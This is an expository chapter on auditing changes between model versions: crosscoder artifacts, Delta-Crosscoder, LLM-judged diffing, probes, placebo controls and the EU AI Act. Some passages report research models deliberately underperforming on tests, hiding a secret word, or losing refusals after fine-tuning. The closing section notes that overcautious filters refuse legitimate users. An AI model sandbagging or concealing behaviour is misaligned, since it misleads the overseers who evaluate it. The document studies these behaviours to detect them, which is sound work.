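Δ compares the lengths of a feature's directions in the base and chat models. It is 1 if only the chat direction has any length, 0 if only the base direction does, and 0.5 if they are equally long. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call a feature chat-only if Δ is above 0.9 and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. A standard crosscoder they trained on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version had 3,176 chat-only features. These features are candidates for concepts that fine-tuning added.

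### How a standard crosscoder produces false differences

Most of the 3,176 features were not specific to the chat model. Minder and colleagues trace the error to the standard crosscoder's L1 penalty, which discourages using too many features. For each feature, the penalty is proportional to fⱼ (‖dⱼ_base‖ + ‖dⱼ_chat‖), and it can produce false chat-only features in two ways.

The first, complete shrinkage, happens when a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model. Suppose that a concept contributes 1 unit to the chat model's activations and 0.35 to the base model's. Write c and b for the crosscoder's reconstructions of these contributions, and let the penalty have a weight of 0.8. Ignoring all other features, training minimizes

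(1 − c)² + (0.35 − b)² + 0.8 (c + b).

The best c is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The best b would be 0.35 − 0.4 = −0.05, but a length can't be negative, so b is 0. Δ is then exactly 1, and the feature counts as chat-only. Without the penalty, c would be 1 and b would be 0.35, so Δ would be 0.825, below the cutoff. With the penalty, the base model's share of the concept becomes part of the crosscoder's reconstruction error.

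Latent decoupling can happen even when a concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose the concept has a strength of 1 and a direction of length 1 in each. The penalty for one shared feature is 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. The penalty for a chat-only feature and a base-only feature that are active on the same texts is 1 × (1 + 0) + 1 × (0 + 1), which is also 2. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared feature, and the base model's version of the concept may end up in other features. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, in which the chat-only and base-only features had a cosine similarity of 1.

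Their test for both errors, latent scaling, checks whether a supposedly chat-only feature helps to explain the base model's activations.

1. Take the feature's chat direction d and its strength f(x) on each of many tokens.
2. Find the number β_base for which β_base f(x) d comes closest to the base model's activations, by least squares.
3. Find β_chat in the same way from the chat model's activations.
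4. Compute the ratio ν = β_base / β_chat. It is near zero if the feature is specific to the chat model and near one if it is equally present in both.

In the shrinkage example, the chat direction has a length of 0.6, so β_base is 0.35/0.6 and β_chat is 1/0.6. Their ratio is 0.35, the concept's true relative strength. To find the cause of a high ratio, Minder and colleagues repeat the calculation separately on the reconstruction and the reconstruction error, which together make up the activations. A high ratio for the error indicates complete shrinkage, because the error contains the concept missing from the reconstruction. A high ratio for the reconstruction indicates latent decoupling, because other features already represent the concept.

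They applied this to all 3,176 features on 50 million tokens, and counted a feature as truly chat-specific only if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio was below 0.5. Most features didn't meet these criteria. Many had reconstruction ratios in the same range as features that the crosscoder classified as shared, and some error ratios were as high as about 0.5. The features that failed were also harder to interpret than those that passed. Crosscoders that other researchers had trained independently showed similar effects.

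Refitting might not have exposed this, because a refit baseline measures only chance variation between training runs, and the penalty pushes every run toward the same kind of error. Detecting the bias required a separate comparison with the base model's activations.

### Removing the penalty

As a remedy, Minder and colleagues recommend training the crosscoder with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features directly by keeping only the strongest in each batch of texts and setting the others to zero. Training then no longer pushes short directions all the way to zero length. The limit also discourages splitting a concept into two features, because that would use two of the available places instead of one.

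With BatchTopK, fewer features counted as chat-only, but most of them passed latent scaling. Minder and colleagues then compared the 3,176 features with the highest Δ from each crosscoder, and the BatchTopK crosscoder had more truly chat-specific ones at every threshold they tried. Its features were easy to interpret. One activates on requests for harmful instructions, another on users stating something false, and a third on hateful stereotypes but not on a question about building a bomb.

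To check whether the features matter for behavior, they fed the base model's activations into the later layers of the chat model and measured how far the resulting next-token predictions were from the chat model's usual ones. They then added the chat directions of selected features and measured how much of this gap closed. For the first nine tokens of a response, the half of the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the higher Δ closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. In the standard crosscoder, the features with the higher Δ did no better than the rest, so ranking its features by Δ would not have shown which ones mattered.

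The repaired crosscoder still misses much of the difference between the models. Using every feature closed 78% of the gap in the first nine tokens but only 59% over full responses. Over full responses, the part of the activations the crosscoder failed to reconstruct contained at least as much information about the chat model's behavior as the part it reconstructed. Behavior could therefore have changed even if a safety report listed no new features. Minder and colleagues also note that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active on different texts. This matters for safety training, which may simply make an existing tendency to refuse apply to more requests.

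BatchTopK may also make features less reproducible. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison of ordinary SAEs, 9.7% of features were unstable with BatchTopK and only 0.3% with an L1 penalty at similar sparsity, although the L1 version reproduced less of the variance (83% versus 89%). If crosscoders behave the same way, using BatchTopK replaces a systematic error with more random variation, and an analyst should train several crosscoders with different seeds before relying on any one feature.

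### Looking for small changes

Even with BatchTopK, a crosscoder can miss a small change between two versions of a model, because it is trained to reconstruct activations and most of what the versions share is larger and more frequent than what differs. Features that belong to only one model can also be hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that these features tend to be active on many texts and to mix several meanings.

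Reserving some features for each model can help a crosscoder find more differences. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) divides the features into a shared set and a set for each model, and prevents each model's own features from contributing to the other's reconstruction. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model, this design found more of the 102 than a standard crosscoder did, but usually also produced more false positives.

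Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for a safety audit, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. That is reasonable if somebody checks each feature, but not if the list itself is used as evidence that a model changed. The design reserves some features as exclusive to one model whether or not the models differ, so it would probably produce exclusive features even for two identical copies of one model.

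*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) addresses small changes without forcing any feature to be exclusive. It makes three additions to a BatchTopK crosscoder.

- An extra term in the training objective rewards the crosscoder for reconstructing the difference between the two models' activations. If Δh is this difference, the term is ‖Δh − (W_ft − W_base) z_Δ‖², where W_ft and W_base hold the directions for the fine-tuned and base models.
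- The list z_Δ contains only the 80% of features that are not designated as shared. The shared features help to reconstruct each model but can't account for the difference, and they have a larger allowance of active features.
- Part of the training text consists of responses that the two models wrote to general prompts. Both models then read every response, so the data contain many passages where the effects of fine-tuning are visible.

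The researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder and other methods on ten models fine-tuned to have a particular odd behavior, such as believing a false claim about baking, hiding a secret word or giving risky financial advice. They steered each model with the three non-shared features that had the most lopsided directions. A method succeeded if at least one of these features changed the behavior as expected and was most active on relevant texts. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, a rival design with designated shared features on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on at most five.

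In the baking example, the unsteered base model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for a cake. When Kassem and colleagues steered it with the feature they had found, it endorsed the claim. Steering provides much better evidence than a feature's name because it shows that the direction affects outputs. Every candidate needs to be steered, since in most of the ten models only the highest-ranked feature had a systematic effect.

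Kassem and colleagues report a false-positive rate of zero across the ten models, but they count a false positive whenever a method finds no useful feature in a model that has changed, which is a miss. Their test on identical models is more informative about false alarms. They trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and, for each feature, divided the length of its direction in the base copy by the sum of its lengths in both copies. The ratios for the non-shared features all lay between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal lengths, and steering with these features revealed no hidden behavior.

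Comparing two identical copies of a model is the equivalent of a refit baseline, which every method of comparing models should have. But it is an easy test, because the copies have the same activations on every text and the difference the method has to reconstruct is always zero. Real fine-tuning changes the activations even when it doesn't change the behavior of interest. A harder test would compare a model with a copy fine-tuned on harmless data, similar to the placebo in the medical advice experiment, and count how many features appear to be new.

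### Letting a language model describe the difference

A developer can also compare two models without using their activations by having a language model read both models' responses, as Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) do in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*.

1. Send the same 1,000 real user prompts to both models.
2. For each prompt, have a language model list the differences between the two responses.
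3. Group similar differences, and have a language model summarize each group as one hypothesis, such as "the new version uses more tables".
4. Test each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. For each pair of responses, a language model judges whether the behavior is stronger in one of them and, if so, which.

A hypothesis's frequency is the share of prompts to which it applies, and its accuracy is how often, on those prompts, the judge picks the model that the hypothesis predicts. For a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that it gives harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%.

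Accuracy also tests whether the two models really differ. If they were the same, a hypothesis would be right only about half the time it applied. A hypothesis that applies to 3.4% of 500 prompts applies to 17, and the chance of being right on all 17 by luck is less than 1 in 100,000. The hypotheses come from a different set of prompts than the test uses, so choosing them after seeing the first set of responses doesn't bias the test.

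Kempf and colleagues compared this method with one that uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The second method runs both models' responses through a separate "reader" model and identifies SAE features that are active more often on one model's responses than on the other's. Neither method needs access to the internals of the models being compared. The two methods produced hypotheses that were about equally accurate and frequent, but they did not always find the same changes.

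| Models compared | Change | Descriptions by a language model | Descriptions from SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before and after fine-tuning on risky financial advice | Gives harmful advice | Found | Found |
| Same | Average response shrank from 496 tokens to 68 | Found | Missed |
| Gemma, before and after fine-tuning to assume that the user is female | Makes the assumption | Missed | Missed |
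| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stable version and later preview | Uses more tables | Found | Found |
| Same | Uses more mathematical notation | Found only indirectly | Found |

The SAE method described changes in terms of particular characters or words, while the language model described the behavior. For Gemini, the SAE method reported more vertical bars and hyphens, and the language model reported more tables used to organize information.

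The Gemini case is the most convincing because Kempf and colleagues confirmed the descriptions by counting. Markdown tables, which are easy to recognize from their punctuation, rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and LaTeX equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. Google had not documented either change. The judge had put the frequency of the hypothesis about tables at 11.4%, close to the counted increase of 13.2 percentage points. Once counting has confirmed a description, it no longer matters which method produced it, as with a difference rule that passes its check.

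Most safety properties are harder to count than tables. The methods can also miss behavior that a model rarely shows. The fine-tuned Gemma model rarely revealed its assumption about the user's gender on these prompts, and only a few of them gave it any occasion to. Both methods missed the assumption and instead found side effects, such as shorter and less detailed responses. Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's internals might have revealed the assumption, and say that neither method has been tested enough to serve as a safety audit by itself.

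### When the features stay and the behavior changes

Access to a model's internals can also give false reassurance, because the model may still represent a concept in the same way after it stops acting on it. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, found this in chatbots fine-tuned for ordinary purposes. For example, Llama 3.1 8B at first refused to explain how to rob a bank, but gave a plan after brief training on a general set of instructions. It still refused after the same amount of training on school mathematics problems.

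Cao and colleagues fitted linear probes to eight chat models before any fine-tuning. Each probe takes the activations at one layer and one token and scores how harmful the request is. They then applied the probes unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions of the models. Like testing an old surrogate on a new model, this avoids refitting, which could hide a change in the activations.

Of the 138 versions, 84 complied with harmful requests at a rate at least 10 percentage points higher than before. However, the old probes still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every version at the last token of the request. Given one harmful and one harmless request chosen at random, the probe scored the harmful one higher at least 99.87% of the time, even in a version that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. An auditor who checked only whether the probes still separated the two kinds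 of request would have missed the increase in compliance.

The change appeared a few tokens later. Before a chatbot answers, the software adds some fixed tokens that mark the start of its turn, and the model computes the first word of its answer at the last of these. At that last token, the probe's scores for harmful requests had moved toward those for harmless ones. In versions whose refusals had weakened, the typical distance between the scores for harmful and harmless requests, relative to their spread, was 38% of its original value, compared with 87% in the other versions. Across all 138 versions, the distance tended to be smaller where compliance had risen more (rank correlation −0.87).

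Some change at this token is normal, since fine-tuning changes how every model begins its answers. As a baseline for this change, Cao and colleagues used a probe for whether a request is longer than usual, which is unrelated to harm. Its separation also fell, to 72% where refusals had held and 58% where they had weakened. The harmfulness probe's separation fell clearly further, to 38%.

The probe's results therefore depended on where it was applied. Nothing appeared to have changed at the request, but at the start of the answer the model appeared to be losing the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. Even there, the probe ranked a harmful request above a harmless one at least 98% of the time, so the distinction remained and only the distance between the two had shrunk. Cao and colleagues stress that a probe measures what the activations contain, not what the model uses. They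 identified the versions that had become less safe by sending each one 288 harmful requests and counting how many it answered.

### Models that report their own changes

Some researchers train models to describe how fine-tuning changed them, and these reports need the same checks as any other description. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one small set of additional weights on many fine-tuned models with known behaviors. Adding these weights to a new model makes it describe its own behaviors. On 56 models with hidden behaviors, an AI investigator that had access to the adapter identified the behavior 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. But the adapter also produced false reports. Two models that deliberately underperformed on tests reported something like this in 33% of responses, but models that did not underperform also reported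 it in 15.8%. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) used 213 publicly available fine-tuned models to study unintended changes in safety. For new models and new types of harm, their best adapter correctly reported whether a Qwen model had become safer, riskier or neither 56% of the time, compared with 48% for always giving the most common answer. For Gemma models, the figures were 52% and 51%. Reports can still reflect changes in a model's behavior. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models on explanations of an earlier version's behavior while keeping the models' behavior close to that version's. Where the correct explanations for the two versions differed, the models' explanations fitted their current behavior in 79%, 82% and 63% of cases on three tasks.

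## Tying a change to a safety intervention

An analyst may confirm on new inputs that a chatbot refuses hazardous requests that its previous version answered. That doesn't show that safety training caused the change, because other parts of the same update, or chance effects of retraining, could have made the chatbot more cautious. The change may also leave in place the danger that the training was meant to reduce. For example, the chatbot may now refuse to discuss the history of chemical weapons but still give instructions for making them.

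Attributing a change in behavior to a safety intervention requires knowing how the updated model would have behaved without the intervention. Comparing it with the old version isn't enough, because the old version also lacks the update's other changes.

### Explaining the transition

Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that developers should explain the transition from one version to the next, instead of explaining each version and comparing the results. They start with a behavior and a metric B that gives each version a score for it. If an intervention turns the model M_pre into M_post, a behavioral shift has occurred when

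|B(M_post) − B(M_pre)| > ε,

where the threshold ε depends on the metric and the application. In their invented example, three successive versions of a medical chatbot tell users to seek immediate help in 85%, 90% and 20% of urgent cases. With a threshold of 10 points, the drop from 90% to 20% is a shift and the rise from 85% to 90% is not.

A change large enough to meet the threshold could still be due to chance. On 50 prompts, a 12-point change is only six prompts, so a report also needs a confidence interval.

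Ciaperoni and colleagues list ten requirements for explaining a shift. Four of them bear on its cause:

- **Aligned measurement.** The analyst uses the same prompts, settings and features for both versions, so that a difference can't come from the measurement.
- **Robustness.** The explanation stays the same when the analyst rephrases the prompts or repeats the training with a new seed.
- **Specificity.** A placebo intervention separates the effect of the real one from what any similar training would have done.
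- **Causal verification.** The explanation makes a prediction that the analyst can test by changing the supposed cause.

A surrogate diff can meet the aligned measurement criterion, and repeating the training and fitting can show whether the diff is robust. But two surrogates can't establish specificity, however faithful they are, because that requires a third model.

### Bad medical advice and a placebo

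Ciaperoni and colleagues applied these requirements in the medical-advice experiment mentioned earlier. Their main model was Qwen2.5 0.5B, which is tiny by current standards at half a billion parameters. The bad advice played down symptoms and discouraged prompt care. They trained the placebo model on correct advice with identical settings. The intervention was harmful, but the same reasoning applies to one meant to improve safety.

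They then gave each model 93 prompts describing urgent medical situations. A response counted as recommending urgent care if it contained a phrase from a list, unless the phrase was negated.

| Model | Recommended urgent care | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.0% | | |
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | 10.8% | −18.3 | −29.0 to −8.6 |
| Fine-tuned on correct advice (placebo) | 36.6% | +7.5 | −4.3 to +18.3 |

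The drop after the bad advice is significant (p = 0.0015) and exceeds the 10-point threshold, though the interval includes drops as small as 8.6 points. Repeating the harmful fine-tuning with three seeds gave rates between 8.6% and 10.8%.

The placebo's change is not significant, but its interval is wide enough to include a rise of 18 points, as large as the fall in the harmful model. The experiment therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning on correct advice leaves the rate unchanged. But ordinary fine-tuning could explain the harmful model's drop only by lowering the rate, and the interval excludes a fall of more than 4.3 points. A direct comparison of the two fine-tuned models is a better test, and it puts the harmful model's rate 25.8 points below the placebo's, with an interval from 14.0 to 37.6.

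This comparison measures the effect of bad advice relative to good advice. If the good advice made the model more willing to recommend urgent care, some of the 25.8 points are due to that. A placebo on another subject avoids this problem, but it differs from the real intervention in both subject and quality. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, Ciaperoni and colleagues fine-tuned the placebo twin on creative writing. The original Llama recommended urgent care for 46.2% of the prompts, the placebo for 48.4%, and the model trained on bad advice for 2.2%. This also eases the worry about the small model, since the effect was larger in a model with 16 times as many parameters.

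The keyword metric is a more serious weakness. The original Qwen model recommended urgent care for only 27 of the 93 urgent prompts. Either the model gives poor advice or the list of phrases misses many suitable recommendations, and we can't tell which from the rate alone. A model could also score lower just by wording the same advice differently. The placebo partly guards against this, because its training text was also medical advice. A language model also rated the safety of the responses from 1 to 5, and the average fell from 3.57 to 1.97 after training on the bad advice.

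### Where in the model the change is

Ciaperoni and colleagues used Integrated Gradients, a method that assigns each word of a prompt a share of the response, to explain the drop. On one representative prompt, the word "headache" had the most influence on the fine-tuned model. But "mild" had gained the most influence relative to the original model, and this held for all three training seeds. Explaining only the fine-tuned model would not have revealed this increase. The researchers describe such differences as correlational, because a word can gain influence without causing the worse advice.

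They tested causation with activation patching. The activations of the original and fine-tuned models differed most at layer 22 of 24. As the fine-tuned model wrote each token, they replaced its activations at that layer with the original model's. The urgent-care rate rose from 10.8% to 22.6%, a gain of 11.8 points (interval 2.2 to 20.4), which recovered about two thirds of the loss from fine-tuning. The reverse patch lowered the original model's rate from 29.0% to 10.8%. Patching the fine-tuned model at layer 3 recovered none of the loss.

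The activations at layer 22 therefore carry much of the change, but this is weak evidence that the layer is special. Once the original's activations are patched in there, the fine-tuning can affect the response only through the two remaining layers. Patching most other late layers might give a similar result, so layer 18 would be a stricter comparison than layer 3. The layer 22 patch also moved the placebo's rate from 36.6% to 28.0%, close to the original's 29.0%. That change was not significant, but it is what one would expect if the patch restores the original's behavior after any kind of fine-tuning.

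In three larger models, of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the activations differed most at the last layer, where patching trivially reproduces the original model's outputs. Ciaperoni and colleagues therefore switched to another measure of difference. By that measure, the largest difference was in the middle layers of two models but still at the last layer of the third, where they patched the third-to-last layer again. Patching made the responses more like the original's in all three models, but the researchers had some freedom in choosing which layer to patch.

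Patching helps to locate a change inside the model. The evidence that bad advice caused the change comes from the placebo.

### When a placebo undercuts an explanation

In the Llama test, Ciaperoni and colleagues also examined how the models respond to wording by adding the clause "but it's probably something serious" to each of the 93 prompts. The original model then recommended urgent care significantly more often, while the rate for the model trained on bad advice rose only from 2.2% to 3.2%. An analyst who compared only these two models would probably conclude that training on bad advice had made the model ignore the user's alarm.

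But the placebo model, trained on creative writing, didn't react significantly either. The reactions of the two fine-tuned models differed by 3.2 points, with an interval from −12.9 to 7.5. Ciaperoni and colleagues conclude that the lost sensitivity is not specific to the medical fine-tuning. The interval is too wide to rule out a specific effect, so it is safer to conclude that the experiment doesn't support one.

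Comparing the same three models, including the placebo, showed clearly that the bad advice caused the fall in urgent-care recommendations, but left no good evidence that it caused the weaker response to alarming words. Claims based on a surrogate diff are usually of the second kind, about how a model responds to particular features. An analyst should therefore fit a surrogate to the placebo model too, even if a placebo has already tied the overall change in behavior to the intervention.

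Safety metrics can also move after changes unrelated to safety. In another of their tests, a model used 0.49 more cautionary phrases per response to medical questions when its prompt included ten worked examples of tasks such as debugging code and cleaning data.

### How much changes when a model is merely retrained

Intervals like those in the medical experiment reflect only variation from the choice of prompts, but retraining also adds variation. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. They ran the same training three times and changed only the seed, which sets the order of the data and the initial values of the added weights.

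| Seed | Accuracy | Answers not in the requested format | Median length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2% | 10% | 132 words |
| 43 | 68.7% | 41% | 148 words |
| 44 | 76.4% | 3% | 152 words |

Accuracy varied by 7.7 points across three training runs. The usual error bar for a test of this size is ±3.4 points, which covers only the choice of questions, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the training variance at about twice that. The check invalidated five conclusions about data and training methods that they had already written down. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation, however, and the standard deviation of 4.4 points has a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

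They also calculate how many runs a comparison needs. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference Δ when the standard deviation between runs is σ, each group needs about

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

training runs. With σ at 4.4 points, a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 runs per group and one of 3.2 points about 40. A drop as large as the 18.3 points in the medical experiment would take only two.

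Other behaviors varied much more or much less than accuracy. The share of answers in the wrong format ranged from 3% to 41% across seeds, while the models almost always reasoned in Greek under every seed. A developer therefore has to measure how much the safety behavior in question varies when the model is retrained.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos also used two placebo controls. The first was a random selection of training examples. They expected 15,607 examples selected for well-structured reasoning to beat the same number of random ones by more than two points, but accuracy was 69.5% with the selected examples and 69.0% with the random ones. In a later stage, they rewarded the model for correct answers, and the share of answers in the wrong format fell from 24% to 2.5%. In the second control, they gave rewards at random and the share stayed flat, which is good evidence that the content of the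 rewards mattered.

An effect that appears in every retrained model can still be attributed to the wrong behavior. All twelve fine-tuned models lost about three points on commonsense questions, which looked like forgetting. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos asked the same questions in a stricter answer format, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points, because fine-tuning had changed how the models expressed their answers rather than what they knew.

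Explanations can change even more than scores do. In *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023) trained small neural networks, then retrained them from the same initial weights on slightly different data. They added the years from 2012 onward to the life expectancy data and a little random noise to the loan data. They then checked how often both models had the same three most important features for a prediction, with each feature's effect in the same direction.

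| Explanation method | Life expectancy | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency (how the output responds to tiny changes in each feature) | 18% | 7% |
| LIME | 27% | 18% |
| SHAP | 13% | 19% |
| SmoothGrad (saliency averaged over nearby inputs) | 91% | 90% |

The models had similar accuracy, but someone comparing their SHAP explanations would have seen a major change after a routine update. Sampling in SHAP and LIME may cause some of the disagreement between the models' explanations. Saliency involves no sampling, so its low agreement reflects a real difference between the models, though perhaps only in how they respond to tiny input changes. SmoothGrad gives a steadier comparison, but its averaging could hide a small change that matters.

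The amount of variation also depends on how the developer trains the model. Under simplifying assumptions, Meyer and colleagues prove that

distance between the two sets of weights ≤ √(L × d / γ) + C.

Here d is the distance between the two datasets, L measures how sharply the first model responds to its inputs, C is a small constant, and γ is the strength of weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. In the experiments, stronger weight decay made explanations more stable. A developer who changes a setting like weight decay along with a safety measure also changes how much the explanations would have moved without the safety measure.

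Neither study covers surrogate trees fitted to language models. A developer can measure the variation directly by training several copies with the intervention and several with the placebo, then fitting a surrogate to each. The permutation test for refits works here too, as long as each surrogate comes from a separate training run, because fitting five surrogates to one model doesn't measure how much retraining would have changed the model.

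### Is evaluation enough?

Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that comparing scores is not a substitute for explaining a change, because evaluation only describes which behavior shifted and when. Without knowing the mechanism, they say, a developer can't anticipate later shifts or target a fix, and a model may pass an audit and then fail after a minor update. They add that new regulations require the evidence that explanations provide.

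Their own experiment supports the objection on the question of attribution. Counting how often three models recommended urgent care showed that the bad advice lowered the rate. The attribution scores and the patching added nothing to that conclusion. An auditor could have reached it without access to the models' internals, but only if the developer supplied the placebo.

The case for explanations is stronger for repairing a model. Ciaperoni and colleagues moved the activations at layer 22 away from a direction typical of the harmful model, and got safer advice without retraining. They also traced a bad response to similar training examples, which a developer could remove. One of these examples treats possible heart-attack symptoms as anxiety. But they didn't test whether an explanation can predict the next shift, which is the benefit an auditor would value most.

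Explanations can also suggest inputs that nobody had thought to test. Given the growing influence of "mild", for example, evaluators could add such words to prompts and count the recommendations again. This would test the hypothesis that the explanation supplied, as with difference rules.

### What the EU AI Act requires after a modification

According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk AI system that has already been assessed is substantially modified. The assessment checks that a system meets the Act's requirements, and high-risk systems include those for hiring and some medical devices. The rule doesn't mention explanations or require developers to identify what caused a change in behavior. Ciaperoni and colleagues write that the AI Act and other regulations require developers to document causal chains when they substantially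 modify a system, which is more than the Act requires.

Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. It sets no numerical threshold. Article 43 exempts changes to systems that keep learning after release, if the provider determined those changes in advance and documented them.

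Other parts of the Act mention explanations and causes, but not in relation to updates. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions. Article 73, on serious incidents, concerns a causal link between a system and an incident. In their sample report on the medical fine-tuning, Ciaperoni and colleagues acknowledge that such a report doesn't establish legal compliance.

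The new assessment must show that the modified system meets the requirements, which is possible without knowing what made it different from the old one. Comparing versions is more useful for deciding whether a modification is substantial. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose corporate members include Apple and Microsoft, describes how unclear that decision can be. For example, an employer might retrain a hiring system on the latest year of applications and slightly shift its performance across demographic groups. As of June 2026, the Commission had not yet issued its guidelines on the question.

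CERRE also describes a hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to set its alarm thresholds afterward. A routine update to the risk system can change which patients set off alarms without any change to the alarm system. A surrogate that includes the risk rating among its features would correctly show that the alarm system's rules are the same, but one fitted only to patients' vital signs could suggest that they had changed.

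The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left the rule on substantial modifications unchanged. It postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for those covered by product-safety laws. For most systems already on the market by then, the requirements apply only after a significant change in design. If a company modifies another provider's high-risk system and so becomes responsible for it, the original provider generally must share documentation and known failure modes, and give technical access for testing. That could help the company compare versions, but the amendment doesn't mention placebo models.

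For most high-risk uses outside product-safety law, including hiring, providers carry out the assessment themselves. If they use surrogates to support it, they may be choosing among equally faithful surrogates while having an interest in the result.

### The evidence each claim needs

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model changed. | Outputs differ more between the two versions than between two runs of the old version on the same inputs. |
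| It changed in this way. | On new inputs, the versions differ where the description predicts and rarely elsewhere. |
| A safety behavior changed by enough to matter. | The analyst sets a metric and threshold in advance and measures both versions on relevant inputs. The confidence interval lies entirely beyond the threshold. |
| Retraining alone would not have done this. | Over several training runs, models with the intervention differ from models without it by more than chance variation between runs would explain. |
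| The intervention caused the change. | A direct comparison with a placebo that lacks only the ingredient in question shows the effect. |
| The intervention made the model safer. | The placebo comparison shows less harmful behavior, and tests on other inputs, including attempts to get around the safeguard, find no new harm that outweighs the gain. |

The bias mitigation in the advertising case involved no retraining, so running the model with and without it is enough to isolate its effect. An intervention that requires training needs both repeated runs and a placebo, which a developer can combine by training the placebo with several seeds.

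The last claim is the hardest to support because a safety metric usually covers only one kind of harm. A chatbot that sent everyone to the emergency room would score 100% on the 93 urgent prompts. Ciaperoni and colleagues' 57 other medical prompts could show whether a model also sends people there unnecessarily. The filter example has the same problem, because many of the newly refused requests may come from students or journalists. Whether refusing them makes the filter safer depends on how much harm its earlier answers did, which comparing the two versions can't measure.
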